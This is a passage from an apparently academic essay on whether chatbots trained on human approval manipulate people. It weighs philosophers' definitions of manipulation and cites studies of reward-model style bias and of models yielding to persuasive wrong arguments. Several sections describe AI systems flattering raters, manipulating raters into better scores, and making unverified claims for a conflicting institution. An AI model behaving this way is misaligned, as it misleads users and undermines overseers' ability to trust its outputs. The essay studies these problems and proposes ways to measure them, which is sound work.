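The training objective determines what benefits the system, for example a higher reward. This is meant to separate influence that the objective systematically encourages from influence that happens by mistake. If flattery clouds raters' judgement and so earns higher ratings, training will produce more of it, and it counts as manipulation under this definition even if nobody wanted the model to flatter.

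*Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, shows why a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent needs a condition like this. In its example, another person's influence fills a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the person hasn't manipulated him. Kenton and colleagues can exclude this case if Daniel's response doesn't benefit the person, and Klenk can exclude it if the effect was accidental. Neither exclusion applies to a habit that a chatbot learned because the habit won approval.

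Perfect raters' approval would raise the model's reward, so the case meets the definition's benefit condition. But they would approve after deliberating well, without false beliefs or pressure, so by this definition the model would not be manipulating them, and Gorin's politician would not be manipulating her voters either. The two accounts disagree most clearly in the perfect-rater case, since the definition depends on how the influence works on its audience, whereas the indifference account depends on why the influencer uses it.

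Kenton and colleagues worry that fallible raters are open to feedback tampering, in which a model manipulates a person into giving it better ratings. They suggest having one person talk to the model and another judge the conversation. This would remove some opportunities for manipulation, such as exploiting a user's wish to hear that they were right, but a false argument could still convince both people.

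The definition applies less clearly to readers who never rate anything. When the woman acts on the chatbot's advice, the model earns no reward, so her response doesn't literally benefit it. To cover her, the definition would have to count the kinds of response that earned the model rewards when they came from raters during training. That seems a reasonable extension, since a habit of persuasion learned on raters also affects readers.

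Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too wide. It covers graphic images that warn people about smoking, and stories and jokes that play on emotions or briefly create false beliefs. They accept this because, for safety, they would prefer to know about all such influence, including the beneficial kind. Klenk objects that a list of alternatives doesn't explain what the different forms of manipulation have in common. Such a list also complicates design, because a remedy for one form may do nothing about another. For example, a disclaimer can expose a hidden influence without making it less likely to bypass reason.

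### Whether the criterion covers too much

Klenk's own criterion may also be too wide. In 2024 Klenk worried that it could make generative AI systems "necessarily manipulative". In the 2021 article, Klenk had accepted that a great many sales would count as manipulative, because sellers don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons, and replied that manipulation need not be wrong. That reply works for classifying influences, but it is less useful to a designer trying to build a non-manipulative chatbot, or to a regulator applying the European Union's AI Act, which treats manipulation as something to prevent. If every chatbot manipulates, they need a further test to tell which ones are objectionable.

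How much the criterion covers depends largely on whether approval is held fixed. If it is, any behaviour learned purely from people's reactions counts as indifferent, however sensible those people were. A teacher might try many explanations and keep the ones that students say helped them understand. With the students' reactions held fixed, the teacher would have kept the same explanations even if none of them had explained anything. Most people would not call this manipulation, at least if the students were good judges of what they had understood.

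Some ordinary conduct is hard to classify on either version. Klenk uses Noggle's example of dressing up for a job interview against the view that any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is manipulation. Dressing up is neither, yet it doesn't look like manipulation. But the candidate wears the suit to make a good impression, and the suit probably doesn't reveal a reason to hire anyone. If it doesn't, dressing up seems to be manipulation under the indifference criterion too.

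A functional reading on which approval can respond to reasons draws a more useful boundary. It still counts the "watch next" panel as manipulative, but not an answer that survived training because it showed people their reasons, even though the training algorithm registered only their approval. However, Klenk's verdict on the politician then needs a different basis, which could be her readiness to deceive voters as soon as doing so benefits her. Researchers can test a model for the same readiness.

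Real raters complicate this boundary because they approve some answers for their reasons, some for their tone, and many for both. If an answer succeeds only partly because it reveals reasons, its function may be mixed, and a definition that treats every influence as either manipulative or not has no obvious way to classify it.

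## Whether indifference comes in degrees set by rater competence

Klenk's 2021 article leaves no room for a partly indifferent model, although that seems a natural description of a model whose answer wins approval partly for its reasons and partly for its tone. The article allows the wrongness of manipulation to vary, "even though an action just is or isn't manipulative". The father who makes his daughter feel guilty and the parents who bribe a child to take medicine are both manipulating, and neither is manipulating more than the other.

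The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an attempt to influence a choice is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising clearly qualifies, a deer warning sign clearly doesn't, and a vivid presentation of a particular mortgage's advantages is borderline. On this definition, a chatbot that gave the woman with the painful knee two good arguments for exercise would manipulate her less than one that urged her to imagine dancing at her granddaughter's wedding.

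Klenk objects that people often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings, so an influence can bypass deliberation harmlessly. Barnhill (2016) also questions whether deliberation is the right test. Sunstein's draft credits Barnhill with a difficult case in which someone uses vivid pictures to change an immediate attraction to a food. Nobody needs to deliberate about such an attraction, but the pictures may still be manipulative.

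Klenk also objects that "sufficiently" brings in a theory of proper influence, whereas the indifference account leaves moral judgement for later. But Sunstein too allows for justified manipulation, as when police officers manipulate a kidnapper. Sunstein's later summary of a book on the subject, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from deliberating, which sounds less like a matter of degree.

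The two views conflict less over a trained model than over a single act. Each of a model's answers might be either manipulative or not, while the model is more indifferent the more of its answers are manipulative, just as a newspaper can be more or less accurate even though each of its sentences is either true or false.

### What the graded proposal says about raters

A model's degree of indifference could be defined as the extent to which its answers would stay the same if the reasons changed but the raters' approval did not. Suppose new trials showed that exercise does nothing for knees like the woman's, but the raters hadn't heard about the trials. A model that learned only from those raters' approval would still recommend exercise, while one that had also learned from recent medical journals might stop.

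Better raters don't make a model less indifferent in this sense. The definition considers only cases in which approval stays the same, and in those cases approval tells the model nothing about the change in reasons, however good the raters usually are. What better raters do is make such cases rarer. If the model follows approval whenever approval changes, then

share of changes in reasons that the answers miss = (share that approval misses) × (share of those that the model misses too)

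Rater competence determines the first factor. The second factor, indifference as the proposal defines it, depends on what else the model has learned from.

| | Approval misses 40% of changes | Approval misses 10% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model learned only from approval | answers miss 40% | answers miss 10% |
| Model learns of half the missed changes elsewhere | answers miss 20% | answers miss 5% |

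In the top row, better raters make the answers much more responsive, although the model is completely indifferent in both columns by the strict definition. Rater competence can therefore set the degree of indifference only if "degree" means the overall share of changes that the answers miss. That share is also what matters to the woman with the painful knee.

Even then, the link with competence isn't proportional. In the first worked example on optimisation, training improved soundness once raters rewarded it about a quarter as much as they rewarded convincingness.

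### Ways to measure indifference

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, which covers one narrow subject, measured how strongly a model's claims were associated with the facts in its product table. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 when the claims are unrelated to the facts and 1 when the facts completely determine the claims. V fell from 0.575 before preference training to 0.269 afterwards. If 1 − V is the degree of indifference, training raised it from about 0.43 to 0.73.

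However, like the Bullshit Index, V ignores the direction of the relationship. V also doesn't show whether an answer helped the customer understand why a feature mattered.

Another test varies the soundness of an answer while holding its persuasive features fixed. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models. It uses prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect AI answer. A model wrote each answer in three styles, which were short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The two answers have the same style in three of them, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect answer does in the other three.

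One prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model scored a correct one-sentence answer at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false answer scored 4.66. Under the reweighting formula with β at 0.1, training on these rewards would multiply the odds of the correct answer against the short false answer by only 1.1, and the odds of the long false answer against the correct one by about 6.

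In 2024 a leading reward model chose the correct answer only 46.6% of the time when style favoured the incorrect one, which is worse than guessing. Reward models have since improved, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 70.1% for one of its models.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove the style bias from their own reward model. They estimated how each training comparison affected the model's reliance on style, reweighted the comparisons accordingly, and retrained the model.

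| Correct answer chosen when | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the correct answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Styles match | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Style favours the incorrect answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows, which reflects reliance on style, shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy with matching styles hardly changed, so the reward model came to rely less on style without becoming better at recognising correct answers. If it picks at random whenever it can't identify the correct answer, 70.6% accuracy means it identifies the correct answer in about 41% of cases and picks at random in the other 59%. Reducing a bias towards formatting therefore doesn't necessarily make a reward model more sensitive to reasons.

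This kind of test can't hold everything persuasive fixed. A false promise of relief within six weeks is attractive because of what it promises, so removing the attraction would change the claim. Shortening an answer can also remove some of its reasons. The test mostly measures whether conclusions are correct. Because it uses a fixed set of answers, it may miss weaknesses that training a model against the reward model would expose.

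Klenk's comparison of the chatbot's answer with the one a reason-revealing system would have given could detect more, including the omissions that make paltering misleading. Researchers could ask several doctors to write the answer that would best show the woman her reasons, then count the considerations the chatbot omitted or exaggerated. Honest doctors would also differ from one another, so a discrepancy would suggest indifference only if it were larger than the usual one between doctors.

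The comparison is limited by the doctors' knowledge, because it can't reveal that an answer omits a consideration if none of them thought of it. Using a second chatbot to write the reference answers would be cheaper, but if raters had trained both chatbots to leave out the same unwelcome facts, the comparison wouldn't reveal the omissions.

### Competence depends on the subject and the model

A rater may be an excellent judge of arithmetic and a poor judge of how a knee will respond to treatment. AI raters probably vary by subject too. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers made models argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then showed those arguments to seven leading models that had just answered the same questions correctly. The models gave up between 20.9% and 80.8% of their correct answers, depending on the subject. They were defending their own answers rather than rating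 someone else's, so these figures only suggest how much AI raters' competence might vary.

A rater's competence also depends on how persuasive the model is. When the researchers used the most effective argument from any model for each question, the share of abandoned answers rose by up to 23.6 percentage points. The models being challenged were the same as before, but they now faced the arguments they were least able to resist. Preference training can likewise select for the arguments that human raters are least able to resist.

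This effect can be large. In a Bradley-Terry model, suppose a rater's judgement gives a sound answer a two-point lead over an unsound one when both are equally well presented. The rater then prefers the sound answer 88% of the time. If training makes the unsound answer one point more persuasive, this falls to 73%. At two points it falls to 50%, and at three to 27%, even though the rater's knowledge hasn't changed. Wen and colleagues' raters similarly made more errors after the model was trained, although its answers were about as correct as before. A developer who measures rater competence only on the starting model's answers may therefore overestimate it.

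Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, explains that this problem is less severe between people because they have roughly equal intellectual and communicative abilities, which limits how far they can exploit one another by subtle means. For example, it is much easier to take someone's life savings with outright lies than with carefully selected truths. A sufficiently persuasive AI model might not face that limit.

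A rater can be hard to persuade without being competent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests AI models on legal decisions, suggests that a model unable to evaluate arguments would find two competing arguments equally convincing, so the stronger one would have little effect on it. A better measure of competence is how much more often a rater yields to good arguments than to bad ones.

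*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) shows why both halves of that measure matter. AI models yielded more often to better-reasoned rebuttals, a sign of competence. But a casual, confident assertion was among the most effective rebuttals, persuading them 84.5% of the time. In response to it, they were only about 17 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

A persuasive model could even change the standard people judge it by. Klenk imagines an AI system that convinces its users that bypassing their reason is a legitimate form of persuasion. Raters who believed this would approve of manipulation while following their instructions conscientiously, and asking them whether the model was manipulative wouldn't reveal the problem.

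### Readers and instructions

A rater can be a better or worse judge than the reader. If lay raters let a false claim about cartilage pass and the model repeats it, a physiotherapist who asks about her knee may notice the error, but a teacher who asks may not. The model is equally unresponsive to the facts in both conversations, but it is more likely to mislead the teacher. A degree of indifference that depends only on the raters doesn't reflect this difference in risk.

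A rater who isn't the reader may also judge more fairly, as paid annotators seemed to do compared with Chatbot Arena voters in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data. Such a rater could protect readers from flattery that the readers themselves would have approved. But the rater doesn't know the reader's circumstances, and Klenk's definition requires the influence to reveal reasons to the reader. A competent rater would therefore have to judge what a reader with less knowledge could understand.

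Competent raters may also be told to reward something other than good reasons. Suppose a private clinic hires experienced surgeons to rate its chatbot's answers and asks them which answer will lead more patients to book an operation. The surgeons know which worries make patients hesitate, so they will probably identify that answer more reliably than lay raters would, and their expertise will make the trained model more manipulative.

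A defender could reply that competence means reliably approving the better-supported answer, so these surgeons are incompetent raters despite their knowledge. This preserves the link between competence and indifference, but it makes competence depend on the developer's instructions as well as the raters' abilities. Hiring more able raters would then not guarantee better training.

Liang and colleagues found some evidence that a system's aims affect its honesty even when its abilities stay the same. They told already trained models to serve both a user and an institution whose interests conflicted with the user's. Unverified claims became about 26 percentage points more common in GPT-4o mini and 27 points more common in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This experiment changed the models' instructions rather than the raters', so it supports the point about raters only indirectly.

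### One overall degree or many

An overall degree of indifference would be an average over questions, so it would depend on which questions people ask. Suppose a model's answers fail to track 5% of changes in reasons in arithmetic and 45% in medical prognosis, and people ask it only about these two subjects. The overall figure is 13% if 80% of the questions are about arithmetic, and 37% if 80% are about prognosis. A company could therefore lower the figure by attracting more pupils with arithmetic homework, without improving the model's medical answers.

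An average is still useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same questions. It is a poor predictor of how well the model will answer a particular reader, especially when the model can distinguish between readers, as it could in the experiment with 2% vulnerable users. The woman with the painful knee needs to know how the model responds to people who have already exercised for a year, and she can learn little about that from its arithmetic score.

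Separate degrees for each kind of question are more informative, but someone has to choose kinds narrow enough to show differences and broad enough to contain enough cases to measure. The most useful divisions are those that the model can recognise and that affect what wins approval, because training can teach the model to behave differently on either side of them. A single answer to one reader gives no rate to measure, so we return to Klenk's question of whether the aim of revealing reasons explains that answer.

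### Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney defines manipulation and deception by their effects on the person influenced. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move people further from what they would endorse doing under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move their beliefs further from those they would endorse under the same conditions. Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if they have seen all the relevant publicly available information and have had enough time to think the matter over.

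Suppose the woman thinks there is a 40% chance that exercise will relieve her pain, and would endorse a figure of 60% after reading everything available and thinking about it. An answer that raises her estimate to 55% brings her closer to that figure. An answer that lowers it to 30% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 85%, because it leaves her 25 points away instead of 20. For more complicated beliefs, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of distance such as KL divergence.

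Choices are harder to place on a scale, so Tarsney compares only two options. If the chatbot's advice leads the woman to have surgery when she would otherwise have waited, the advice is manipulative provided that, under semi-ideal conditions, she would regard surgery as the worse option for her.

On Tarsney's standard, rater competence matters because competent raters' approval is a better guide to what people would endorse with more information and time. Training on quick verdicts, like those of Wen and colleagues' raters, favours outputs that convince people in three minutes, including some that would no longer convince them after a careful reading. The strict version of the indifference account can't explain the value of competence in this way, because it holds approval fixed.

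Tarsney's definition also handles most of the difficulties for a graded account better. It applies to a particular question or choice and to the person the statement addresses, so it doesn't require an overall degree or the assumption that raters and readers are alike. If a model becomes more persuasive and misleads readers further, the measured distance grows even if the raters stay the same. Under this definition, the clinic's chatbot would also be manipulative if its answers led patients to operations they wouldn't endorse, no matter how skilled the surgeons who rated it were.

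But the standard doesn't always favour good reasons, because people can reason badly even in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose the woman would read all the research and still wrongly conclude that exercise was destroying her knee. An answer that persuaded her otherwise would be deceptive by Tarsney's definition, even if a competent rater would rightly approve it. Tarsney accepts a standard based on people's own judgement because the alternative would let developers or regulators decide what people ought to believe. The inheritance argument is about the reasons there actually are, so its defenders can't accept that standard as easily.

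Tarsney's standard is also broader than Klenk's in that it covers honest mistakes that systematically mislead people, which ordinary speakers would hardly call manipulation. It is narrower in that it does not count a model trained by perfect raters, or Gorin's politician, as manipulative if their audiences end up closer to what those audiences would endorse. The indifference of the model and the politician could still help predict what they would do with a more gullible audience. Tarsney similarly suggests that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances.

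To apply the standard directly, researchers would compare people's beliefs and choices before they read a model's answers, after they read them, and after a thorough investigation of their own. Tarsney estimates that testing one model properly would take thousands of hours of human work, so testing every customised version is unrealistic. He therefore proposes "defensive" AI systems that would add missing context to other models' statements. Developers could train these systems by rewarding statements that move people's beliefs towards the conclusions they reach after sustained inquiry. Alternatively, they could still train on approval, but have raters investigate the matter themselves before scoring the added context.
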